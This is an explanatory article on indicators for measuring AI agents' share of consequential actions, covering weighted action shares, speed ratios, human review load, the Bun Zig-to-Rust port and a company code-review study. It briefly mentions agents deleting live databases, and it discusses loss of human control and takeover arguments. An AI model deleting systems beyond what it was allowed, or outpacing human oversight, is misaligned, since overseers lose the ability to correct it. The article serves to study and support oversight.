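# Indicators for measuring how much consequential action is taken by AI systems

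## The idea of counting what AI systems do

Indicators of AI action are statistics that would show how much of the activity in an office, a market or a government AI systems carry out, compared with people. The chatbots that most people know return text, which a person has to act on before it affects anyone else. Interest in these indicators followed as companies connected the same kind of software to email accounts, payment services and whole computers, where it can act directly. Public counts of how often it does so are scarce. Stein (2026) wrote in *How are AI agents used?* that developers, researchers and governments lack an understanding of how people use such systems and for which tasks.

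### From producing text to taking action

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which produces text in response to text. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web search, a calendar or a service that sends email. There is little agreement on the definition beyond this. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses that the models direct their own processes and use of tools. The disagreement is less of a problem for counting than it might seem, because a tool call, meaning one use of a tool by an agent, can leave a record whatever the product is called. Tool calls are also the smallest events that providers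 routinely log.

Suppose a manager asks an AI system to move Thursday's meeting with Anna to Friday morning and to let her know. A system without tools can write the note to Anna, but the manager still has to look up Friday, change the calendar, paste the note into an email and send it. An agent does all of this through a series of tool calls. The model first produces a short structured message that names the calendar tool and the day to look up. The software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, which shows that ten o'clock is free. A second call moves the meeting, and a third emails Anna. Anna, who has never used the agent, reads the message and turns down something else for Friday at ten.

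Stein sorts tools by their direct impact. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools modify something outside the agent. On that scheme the log of the manager's request holds three tool calls and two actions, and of the two only the email is hard to take back. (How much more an email should count than a calendar entry is a question of consequence weights, the numbers that make an important action count for more than a trivial one.)

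*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) contrasts an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The first works in what the paper calls a mediated environment, where it can influence the world only through a human intermediary. A count of AI actions would leave this adviser out entirely, even if its clients followed every recommendation.

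### Capability, adoption and action

Most published figures about AI measure either what systems can do in tests or how many people and firms use them. Both are easy to mistake for a measure of what the systems do in the world.

Some existing indicators measure capability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon": the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, a website that collects such figures, gives roughly 17 hours for April 2026, although METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon describes how hard a task a model can finish under test conditions. A model with a very long horizon takes no action in the world until somebody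 connects it to a system it can act on, while a much weaker model inside a busy payment system might act thousands of times a day. The AI Capability Indicators of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, rate AI on scales such as language and also don't measure how much AI systems do.

The US Census Bureau measures adoption by asking firms whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (by the economist Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). This share counts each firm once, so a bakery that drafts its menu with a chatbot adds as much to it as a broker whose agents place orders all day. If the broker's agents start to place ten times as many orders, the share does not change. Stein adds that user surveys often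 fail to separate the use of language models from the use of agents, which is the distinction that matters here.

Stein's own data come closer to measuring action. They cover 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, that developers had published through the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting models to tools. Stein estimated use from download figures, which were available for about 42,500 of the tools. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of that estimated use over the sixteen months. This is good evidence that agents have moved from reading towards doing, at least among people who get tools from public developer sites, but it is not a count of actions. Stein could not observe whether anyone's agent ever called a downloaded tool. The 65% is also a share of AI agents' tool use, not of all human and AI activity, so it would be the same even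 if people still did nearly everything.

### Why anyone wants such a count

People who ask for action measures mostly worry that decisions are moving from humans to AI systems. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the US research institute RAND, described this worry in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). He said that handing a decision to an AI system may make perfect sense each time, but that thousands or millions of such moves can add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. He therefore wants to track over time how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and whether an AI system has authority over one task or many. Writers on the subject call the outcome he fears gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government.

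Counting what AI systems do could also reveal a loss of human control while people can still reverse it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) cites theories that human decision-making can erode to a point where the skills, institutions and political standing needed to reclaim it no longer exist. An indicator that changes only after that point would come too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about military AI, warning that small decreases in human control could go undetected until people have already ceded authority.

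AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* links a growing number of machine decisions to a loss of control in three steps: AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, people therefore allocate most decisions to them wherever competence matters, and humans lose control of the future if AI systems make most decisions. The same page gives the main objection, that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions". The objection has force, since a spam filter sorts more messages in a day than any clerk could and its owner is better off for it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, makes a similar point about programming, that people who use AI to write all of their code are not necessarily disempowered.

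A count of actions therefore cannot settle the argument alone, but it would replace some of the guesswork about the middle step, the claim that most decisions will move to machines. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), a Pew Research Center report, could offer only expert opinion on this question, and the experts split over how much control people would keep over essential decisions.

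### Speed, scale, scope and the action share

The comparison between AI systems and people has three parts. Speed is how fast actions are taken, scale is how many are taken, and scope is across how many kinds of activity and places. Scale has the simplest arithmetic. The action share is the number of actions taken by AI systems divided by all actions of that kind, human and AI:

action share = AI actions ÷ (AI actions + human actions)

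Much of the difficulty in measuring the share of actions taken by AI systems is in the denominator, which includes actions by people. Suppose an insurer's staff approve 9,000 refunds a month and its AI agents approve 1,000. The action share for refunds is 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 10%. If the agents then approve 9,000 while the staff still approve 9,000, the share rises to 50%. If the staff then drop to 1,000, the share reaches 90%, although the agents approve no more than before. Someone who saw only the agents' logs could not tell the last two months apart. The problem is general, since providers log tool calls and seldom know what people did in the same field.

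The numerator and denominator also need the same unit. An agent might make forty tool calls to settle one refund, while a clerk's phone calls and glances at a file leave no matching record. If each settled one refund, counting the agent's forty tool calls against the clerk's one refund would give an action share of 98%, even though each did half the work. It is more sensible to count refunds, since both the clerk and the agent produce them.

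The action share doesn't measure speed or scope. The insurer's agents may settle a refund in seconds, while a clerk needs ten minutes. If the firm also lets the agents hire staff and buy supplies, their scope widens but their share of refunds stays the same. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* uses a car to explain why speed matters. Stopping distance includes the distance the car covers before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to use them.

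### Who proposed the comparison

Searches of preprint archives and the open web, but not news reports, found no clear originator for the idea of comparing AI and human action in speed, scale and scope together, and no agreed index that does so. Comparisons of speed, scale and scope have separate histories.

Speed is the oldest idea for measuring what AI systems do. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*, under a line warning that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". Much later, the essay *Gnirut* (2018) predicted that people will silently hand over most of their choices and described an "AI-to-human ratio" that moves from one device per person to one device for several people, then to some devices for many. Because this ratio compares the number of devices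 with the number of people who rely on them, a device that makes one choice a day for its owner counts as much as one that makes a thousand.

Critch and Russell (2023) proposed something closer to official statistics in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI. They described companies gradually handing control to AI systems under competitive pressure, as they automate to work faster and then prefer to trade with other automated companies. As a remedy, they suggested that companies file auditable reports on their use of computing and communications, much as they already account for money and controlled substances, and that an institution monitor the worldwide total. The institution would also judge whether humanity could still shut down or redirect what they called the algorithmic economy. Computing power is an input, however, and the same amount can be used to answer trivia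 questions or run a trading desk.

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) propose economic measures that include the action share for one kind of action, major corporate decisions. They would measure the fraction of these decisions made primarily by AI systems, as well as the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. They did not collect data for these measures.

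Several attempts to collect data followed in 2026, and they measure different things. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates conversations between people and chatbots, partly by their potential to lead to actions that do not express the user's own values. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) includes a survey of how far AI is involved in high-stakes research decisions, such as which models to train and release. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses public statistics on investment, adoption and robots, and *Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard of such indicators. Moon and Boudreaux instead use the mathematics of group choice. They ask which groups are "decisive", meaning able to settle an outcome, how many members the smallest such group has, and how many of those members are human. On a committee of five where three votes win, the smallest decisive group has three members, so the warning sign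 is three AI systems holding seats. Calculating their measures requires knowing who holds a vote, but does not require a log of actions.

Moon and Boudreaux state that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion they describe. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise treats indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions as not yet developed.

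The closest thing to a combined measure comes from business research. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) includes a questionnaire that covers scale, speed and scope. It records what fraction of a firm's recurring decisions AI recommends or fully automates, whether its AI systems can decide in under a second, and in how many functions, such as finance or hiring, they do so. But the questionnaire has a different purpose, and it gives its top score to firms where AI fully automates more than 55% of decisions and people review only the exceptions, which is roughly the condition Boudreaux fears. Its answer bands also tie the share of decisions to the degree of supervision, pairing 10–30% with human approval and 30–55% with a human right to override. A firm where AI recommends 80% of decisions and a person approves each one fits none of the bands. Measuring the fraction of decisions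 also gives a small price change the same weight as the choice of a main supplier.

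## What counts as a consequential action and how to weight it

Before computing an action share, one must decide what counts as one action and how much more an important action should count than a trivial one. A consequential action changes something outside the AI system, and its effects matter to someone or are hard to undo. A wire transfer to a supplier clearly qualifies and a spelling correction in a private draft does not, but much of what agents do falls in between. The share can change by tens of percentage points depending on how these intermediate cases are handled.

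### Choosing the unit

Tokens are the easiest thing to count. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies usually charge for their models by the token. A token count mostly reflects how much text a model handles. An agent that reads a 300-page contract and takes no action uses far more tokens than one that sends a payment order of a few words. Stein cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, in which tool-calling accounted for about 15% of tokens by late 2025. Human actions aren't measured in tokens, so the total can't be compared with a human figure.

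Tool calls are closer to actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls from customers' software. It used the single call as its unit because Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into sessions. As a result, long chains of small steps dominate the sample. An agent that edits a file fifty times adds at least fifty calls, while an agent that moves a company's entire cash reserve with one payment call adds one. A single call can also contain many actions, for example when an agent runs a program it wrote to delete ten thousand records.

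A count of completed tasks would treat fifty edits made for one task as one piece of work, and it could also be applied to people. But it is hard to define where a task begins and ends. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) discusses the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." To carry it out, an agent might search for flights, place a hold on a fare, buy a ticket and notify the traveller. A task count records all of this as one task, the same as renaming a folder. If the agent buys the ticket but crashes before finishing, a count of completed tasks records nothing.

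Decisions are the unit closest to what people worry about when they ask who is in charge, but they are the hardest to observe. If an agent prepares a refund and a manager approves it with one click, the records show a human decision, however little thought the manager gave it. Counting decisions can also miss scale. A manager who rules that all refunds under $50 go out automatically makes one decision that settles thousands of refunds.

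Transactions such as payments, trades and refunds are convenient to measure because firms already record them, with an amount, in the same form whether a person or a machine starts them. Stein suggests that financial monitors could track agents' share of all transactions. This count is too high when a trading program splits one large order into hundreds of small ones, and it omits actions that involve no payment, such as deleting a database or changing a patient's medication. It also requires identifying which transactions came from agents, and Stein warns that agents using websites built for people are hard to tell from human users.

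The choice of unit affects published figures. Computer and mathematical work makes up 65.8% of the public agent tools that Stein collected but 92.0% of their downloads. No unit suits every field, but the best one is usually an event that both people and agents produce, such as the insurer's refunds. Tool calls are a fallback for work that produces no such event.

Whatever the unit, a log has to hold more than the text the agent produced. Armesto and Kolb define an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time. A letter to a customer has the same content whether the agent saves it as a draft or sends it, but only sending it affects the customer.

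### Perception, reasoning and action tools

Many tool calls are not actions, so Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates action tools from perception and reasoning tools. A language model read each tool's name, description and expected inputs and assigned it one of eleven functions, following a scheme from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Perception is a single function that covers database queries, web searches and reading a screen. Reasoning covers planning, calculation and memory. Action covers logging in, controlling a computer, running code, using services such as calendars, operating machines, contacting people and directing other agents.

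Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools to check the model's labels, and they agreed with it 81% of the time. Some labels that everybody accepts are still poor guides to how consequential a tool's use is. Running code counts as action even when the program only averages a column of numbers, while querying a database counts as perception even when the agent irreversibly discloses a patient's medical record to the wrong person.

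General-purpose tools are a larger problem. A tool that clicks a mouse can open a menu or submit a tax return, and it gets the same label either way. Stein concedes that the method cannot meaningfully classify what agents do with such tools, which made up about half of downloads by early 2026. The download figures are also distorted, because Stein had to assume that each download of a package means one use of every tool in it. A package with nine action tools and one search tool therefore adds nine uses of action tools, even if its user only searches. The split is useful for discarding calls that probably changed nothing, but it cannot rank the remaining calls by how consequential they are.

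### Rating stakes by occupation

Stein grades them using ratings from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Workers surveyed for O\*NET rate the results their decisions usually have on other people, or on their employer's image, reputation or finances, from "no results" to "very important results". Each occupation's score is the average of these ratings, which Stein uses on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores below 50 mean low stakes, 50 to 75 medium and above 75 high.

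A model then links each tool to an occupation by picking one of 12 broad fields, then one of about 400 clusters of tasks, then one of 18,796 specific tasks. Each task belongs to an occupation, and the tool gets that occupation's score. The method is attractive because the ratings already exist for almost 900 occupations, they come from people who do the work, and no AI company helped produce them.

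The rankings are strange, however, with bicycle repairers slightly above chief executives and far above software developers. In O\*NET's *Software Developers*, 49% of respondents report that their decisions have moderate results, 31% minor results and 13% none. In O\*NET's *Bicycle Repairers*, 82% report very important results. Singulariki's *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results*, an independent compilation of the database, gives average ratings out of 5 of 2.55 for software developers, 4.75 for chief executives and 4.79 for bicycle repairers. On a scale from 0 to 100, developers score about 39, which is low stakes, and bicycle repairers about 95, which is high.

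The survey records how much people think their decisions matter within their own job, and it has no common scale across jobs. Bicycle repairers have reason to rate their decisions as important, since a badly fitted brake can kill a customer, but a developer's faulty update can reach millions of computers. Stein calls the absolute values "meaningless and imprecise", which is in tension with using fixed cut-offs at 50 and 75.

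A more serious fault is that the rating describes a job, while the tool may do only a small part of it. O\*NET's *Work Context* data file rates occupations, so a tool that resizes X-ray images gets the same score as one that prescribes drugs if the model links both to the same kind of doctor. In Stein's data, tools for high-stakes occupations mostly support the lower-stakes parts of the work, such as medical tools that process images but cannot authorise prescriptions. Conversely, Stein mentions agents that deleted live databases by mistake, and a tool able to do that could get a low score because its users are software developers.

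Workers in the same surveys also rate how serious a mistake would usually be if they could not easily correct it. Among bicycle repairers, 32% answer "extremely serious", and among software developers, 30% answer "fairly serious". This question fits the purpose better because it takes reversibility into account, but its answers also describe whole occupations.

Another option is to weight fields of work by their size in the economy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) matches test tasks for agents to O\*NET occupations and compares them with the number of people in each field and their total pay. Computer and mathematical jobs account for 7.6% of US employment, so employment weights would stop programming, which makes up 92% of Stein's downloads, from dominating an economy-wide index. These weights would not help to grade single actions,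 because the number of people in a field is a poor guide to the effect of any one action.

### Risk scores from a model

Anthropic's researchers had Claude read each tool call in context and score its risk from 1, for an action with no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for one that could cause substantial harm. They then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores. This method can give a trivial image tool in a hospital a 1, which the occupational rating does not allow.

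Some of the averages are also odd. Showing patients' medical records scored 4.4 and moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 4.8, but trading cryptocurrency autonomously for profit scored only 2.2, not far above sending meeting reminders at 1.7. Using these scores as weights would make one cryptocurrency trade count as much as about 1.3 meeting reminders.

Anthropic discourages such a reading. The researchers set no fixed criteria for each level and relied on Claude's general judgment, so the scores are useful for comparing actions but mean little individually. A weighted share requires knowing how many reminders equal one trade, not just that a trade is riskier. Also, if the scores were used as weights, no action could count for more than ten harmless ones, because the scale stops at 10.

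The evidence behind each score has further problems. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades Claude ordered went through, and it believes that many of the calls that appeared to steal data were security tests. An average can hide one enormous trade among thousands of tiny ones. Anthropic also leaves out groups of calls that come from too few customers, and these could easily include a rare but grave use of agents. Claude was also scoring calls that Claude had made. The researchers validated the scores against internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from reading customers' data themselves.

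### Reversibility, money and people affected

One can try to measure an action's effects directly rather than rely on a job title or a model's opinion. Reversibility matters most for human control, because people can still correct an action they can undo. Anthropic assessed reversibility separately from risk and estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reversibility does not measure harm, however, and an email that can't be taken back is usually harmless. A fund that sells shares by mistake can buy them back, but perhaps at a far higher price.

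The amount of money moved is a natural measure for payments and applies equally to people and AI agents, but it doesn't always reflect how much a payment matters. A treasurer who moves $50 million between two accounts of the same company changes very little, whereas an official who wrongly stops a $400 benefit payment may cause a family to lose its home. Counting the people affected has a similar weakness, since a new button colour on a popular website would count for more than a wrong diagnosis that harms one person.

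Stein recommends that future work grade actions by how long their effects last, how reversible they are and how much they change, possibly with a different scheme for each sector. Stein's scale for payment tools is an example of what a sector's scheme might look like. Its five levels, from 0 to 4, are no payment function, reading payment information, creating a payment request, paying through a company such as PayPal, and sending money directly, as with cryptocurrency. Human reviewers agreed with the model's ratings 83% of the time. The scale measures how close a tool comes to moving money unaided, but not how much money it moves.

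Grading actions one at a time also misses the effects of combining them. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an institution that lets a user draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both in one workflow. Each step alone deserves a modest weight, but an agent that does both in one workflow bypasses a safeguard against fraud, which the sum of the two weights doesn't reflect.

### The weighted action share

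Once each action has a weight, the action share extends easily:

weighted action share = sum of the weights of AI actions ÷ sum of the weights of all actions

If every weight is 1, the weighted action share equals the ordinary action share. Suppose an office carries out 1,000 minor actions with weight 1 and 100 major actions with weight 100 in a month, and AI agents take 900 of the minor actions and 10 of the major ones. By count, the agents' share is 910 ÷ 1,100, or 82.7%. By weight, it is (900 + 10 × 100) ÷ (1,000 + 100 × 100) = 1,900 ÷ 11,000, or 17.3%.

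In the next month, the agents take 30 of the major actions, three times as many as before, and nothing else changes. Their share by count rises only from 82.7% to 84.5%, while their weighted share doubles from 17.3% to 35.5%. Someone tracking only the count could easily miss the change.

The weight of 100 was an arbitrary choice, so it is worth checking how much depends on it.

| Weight of a major action | AI share with 10 major actions | AI share with 30 major actions |
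|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.7% | 84.5% |
| 50 | 23.3% | 40.0% |
| 100 | 17.3% | 35.5% |
| 200 | 13.8% | 32.9% |

Halving the weight from 100 to 50 raises the first month's share by six percentage points, although nobody in the office has done anything differently. The increase between the two months changes less, from 18.2 points to 16.7. This suggests that the trend is more reliable than the level, provided the weight stays the same. If the office switched from 100 to 50 between the two months, it would report a jump from 17.3% to 40.0%, partly because of the switch.

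Sometimes the weight even determines whether the AI share rises or falls. Suppose that in the second month the agents take 30 major actions but only 500 minor ones, because staff have taken back some of the routine work. The AI share rises from 17.3% to 31.8% with a weight of 100, but falls from 50% to 40% with a weight of 10. It stays the same with a weight of 20, because the 20 extra major actions then offset the drop of 400 minor ones.

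Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes. If a classifier wrongly marks 1% of the agents' 900 minor actions in the first month as major, which is 9 actions, the weighted share rises from 17.3% to 23.5%. By comparison, the human reviewers disagreed with Stein's model on roughly a fifth of its much simpler labels.

### Who should set the weights

Someone has to judge how many minor actions equal one major action, because no measurement can establish it, and the people who know most about the actions tend to have a stake in the result. AI companies, for example, see the tool calls but also have an interest in how the figures look. It isn't obvious which weights they would prefer. In the office above, people still take most of the major actions, so weighting those actions more heavily lowers the AI share. A company that wanted to stay below a limit on its AI share could therefore argue for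 heavier weights on major actions and appear cautious.

The firms that use agents know better what an action does in their own business, and many already grade actions when they set limits on who may approve what. In Armesto and Kolb's travel example, the agent may rebook a domestic trip alone if the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200, and passes anything else to a person. Limits like these could be an easy source of weights, since they show where a firm thinks the stakes begin to matter. But they mainly reflect what a mistake would cost the firm, and the same mistake might matter much more or less to a patient or a benefit claimant.

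This makes a public body the better choice, probably one for each sector, with a formal say for the people affected. Finance is a plausible place to start because Stein's monitoring of agent tools is already part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Weights that compare actions across sectors, such as a payment against a change of medication, are much more contentious. A regulator can avoid them by publishing a separate share for each sector.

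Within a sector, the body should set the weights before the data arrive. When it revises them, it should recalculate the earlier figures with the new weights. It should also publish the unweighted counts for each class of action. In the office example, those counts would show that the agents' share of major actions rose from 10% to 30%, whatever weights are chosen.

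## Comparing the speed of AI and human action

The action share leaves out speed, which needs its own measures mainly because people can only check and correct actions if they have time.

### Speed ratio and time to intervene

The simplest measure is the time a worker takes to finish a task. Dividing the human time by the AI time for the same task gives a speed ratio:

speed ratio = human time per task ÷ AI time per task

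If an insurance clerk settles a refund in ten minutes and an AI agent settles one in twenty seconds, the ratio of human time to AI time is 600 ÷ 20 = 30. Both times have to cover the same work, so if a colleague spends four minutes per refund instructing the agent and correcting its result, the AI time rises to 260 seconds and the ratio falls to about 2.3.

A high speed ratio doesn't mean that nobody could stop the agent. That depends on how long an action takes to have its effect, compared with how long a person needs to notice the action and stop it:

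time left to intervene = time until the effect − (wait until the next check + time to spot the problem + time to stop it)

Suppose an AI agent orders a wrong payment at 2 p.m. and the bank sends the money at 6 p.m. A supervisor looks at the orders every two hours, needs ten minutes to spot the mistake and five more to cancel the order. In the worst case, the supervisor cancels the order two and a quarter hours after it was placed, which leaves an hour and three quarters to spare. If the bank switches to instant payments, the supervisor can no longer stop the payment, although the agent is no faster than before.

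People often confuse the time a machine needs to produce an output with the time a person has to respond. For example, Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) contrasts the 30 minutes that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had in 1983 to judge a false warning of nuclear attack with the milliseconds in which automated systems decide. A system that decides in a millisecond can still leave people a day to object if its decisions take effect the next day.

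### Review load

Even if a person could stop any single action in time, there may be too many actions to check. The review load is the human time needed to check AI actions, per hour of AI operation:

review load = actions per hour × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

If an agent makes 600 tool calls an hour and each takes a person 30 seconds to check, every hour of operation requires 5 hours of review (600 × 30 ÷ 3,600). An agent running around the clock would require 120 hours of review a day, or fifteen people working eight-hour shifts. At this rate, one person can check at most 120 calls an hour.

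Checking one call in ten cuts the review load to half an hour. But if the reviewer picks calls at random, they have a 90% chance of missing any given bad call, and if there are five bad calls, they will miss all of them 59% of the time. Random checks can reveal a mistake that an agent makes often, but they will probably miss a single disastrous call. Reviewers could instead check only irreversible calls. If these make up 0.8% of calls, as Anthropic estimated for its own customers, that is about five calls an hour and less than three minutes of review. This works only if someone can identify those calls beforehand, and each one probably deserves more than 30 seconds.

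Seconds per review is the least reliable number in the formula, because reviewers can work faster by catching fewer errors. Most of the evidence comes from code review, in which people read software changes before they go into use. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that reading at most 200 lines an hour was effective, though even then individual reviewers caught only somewhat more than half of the defects. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a study of code inspections in which the error detection rate fell from 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour to 0.8% at 750.

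*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports a similar gap at one organisation, where developers who reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while colleagues who reviewed it at a little over 200 found 68%. Some of that difference may come from the colleagues not having written the code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which covers 2,500 reviews at Cisco, allows a faster pace of 400 to 500 lines an hour, in sessions of no more than about an hour. The company that sold Cisco its review software did the analysis. Published figures for review load should therefore use the time reviewers actually spend and include some evidence of how many mistakes they catch at that pace.

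### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

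Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. He ran about 50 workflows, automated loops in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. In a typical loop, one copy of Claude wrote code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The first translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Most of the remaining time went into getting the code to compile and pass Bun's tests. Sumner merged the result, which added 1,009,272 lines, eleven days after the start.

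He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Taking a working year as 2,000 hours, this one project has three very different speed ratios:

| What the ratio compares | By hand | With agents | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 365 days | 11 days | about 33 |
| Human working time | 6,000 hours | up to 264 hours | about 23 or more |
| Working time of engineers and of agents | 6,000 hours | up to 16,896 hours | about 0.36 or more |

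The last row understates the ratio because it assumes that all 64 agents worked for the full eleven days, which they did not. Even so, much of the gain clearly came from running many agents day and night rather than from the speed of each. All three ratios also depend on Sumner's guess about how long people would have taken. He adds that his team would never have done the rewrite by hand, so the agents did not replace a year of human work.

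Sumner read a lot of the new code himself, but he cannot have read all of it carefully. Reading 1,009,272 lines would take 5,046 hours, or about two and a half working years, at Kemerer and Paulk's 200 lines an hour, and 2,019 hours, or one working year, at 500 lines an hour. To read everything within the eleven days, he would have needed to read about 3,800 lines an hour without sleeping. According to AgileConnection, someone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Some of the added lines were no doubt trivial, but even the original 535,496 lines would take 2,677 hours at 200 an hour. At that rate, reading every added line gives an average review load of 19 hours per hour of operation over the project's 264 hours. At the peak of 1,300 lines a minute, the load is 390 hours per hour.

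Sumner relied instead on the AI reviewers and on a test suite with more than a million checks. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions that produced the code rather than fixing the code by hand. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 older bugs and introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and broke), all since fixed. One regression came from a placeholder number that the agents had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded. The programmer Simon Willison independently checked that the port was in use and found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code (Willison, 2026).

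The port is good evidence that careful automated checking can replace line-by-line reading for some work. But it was an unusually favourable case, because Bun already had tests that did not depend on the language it was written in, whereas an agent that answers customers' complaints has no such tests.

### A company that doubled its output

The Bun port was one project by one expert. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a whole company, whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of when each developer used AI tools.

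The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end of this period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

Not all of the increase is due to AI. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of use. However, developers chose when to start, and two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

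Code review changed more clearly. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer from 39% to 21%. The share that humans approved without a written comment stayed at about half. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

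These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing. If the earlier shares also held in early 2025, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, so people were carefully reviewing more pull requests than before but not keeping up with the total.

Meanwhile, the usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as roughly flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that review still worked. The merge rate would also be very high if reviewers approved everything without reading it. A change gets undone only if someone notices a fault and chooses to remove the change rather than patch it, so hidden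 faults and code that is hard to maintain don't show up in these figures. He and colleagues list most of these limits.

The rates may also have stayed flat because human review never caught many serious faults. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents make human inspection obsolete, and cites research at Microsoft which found that reviews rarely caught deep logic errors and were mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. The studies of reading speed don't contradict this, as they mostly measured slow, deliberate inspection. But if the main benefit of review is sharing knowledge, a company that reviews less will have fewer people who understand its software, and its staff would struggle to take over from the agents.

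It is unclear how typical the company is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people kept reviewing about 80% of pull requests written without AI. The median gap in review rate for AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, and it disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% among contributors classed as operators of agent fleets, but they were already unusual, since their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

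### Four factors for timely intervention

An older paper, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), suggested rating AI systems on four factors that determine whether an operator can prevent an accident. The proposal draws on research into accidents in complex systems such as nuclear plants. The Bun agents are a useful test case because Sumner describes their work in detail.

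| Factor | Scale | Bun agents before the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay: how long an output takes to have a significant effect | Order of magnitude, such as seconds or hours | Seconds for files on the shared machine, weeks for users |
| Observability: how well people can understand the system's state | 0 (black box) to 5 (trivial to understand) | High for the code, low for the model's inner workings |
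| Human attention: how much an operator monitors the system | Time per day, or the interval between checks | One engineer for most of the eleven days |
| Correctability: how easily an operator can fix a failure | 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial) | High, since Sumner could discard the new code |

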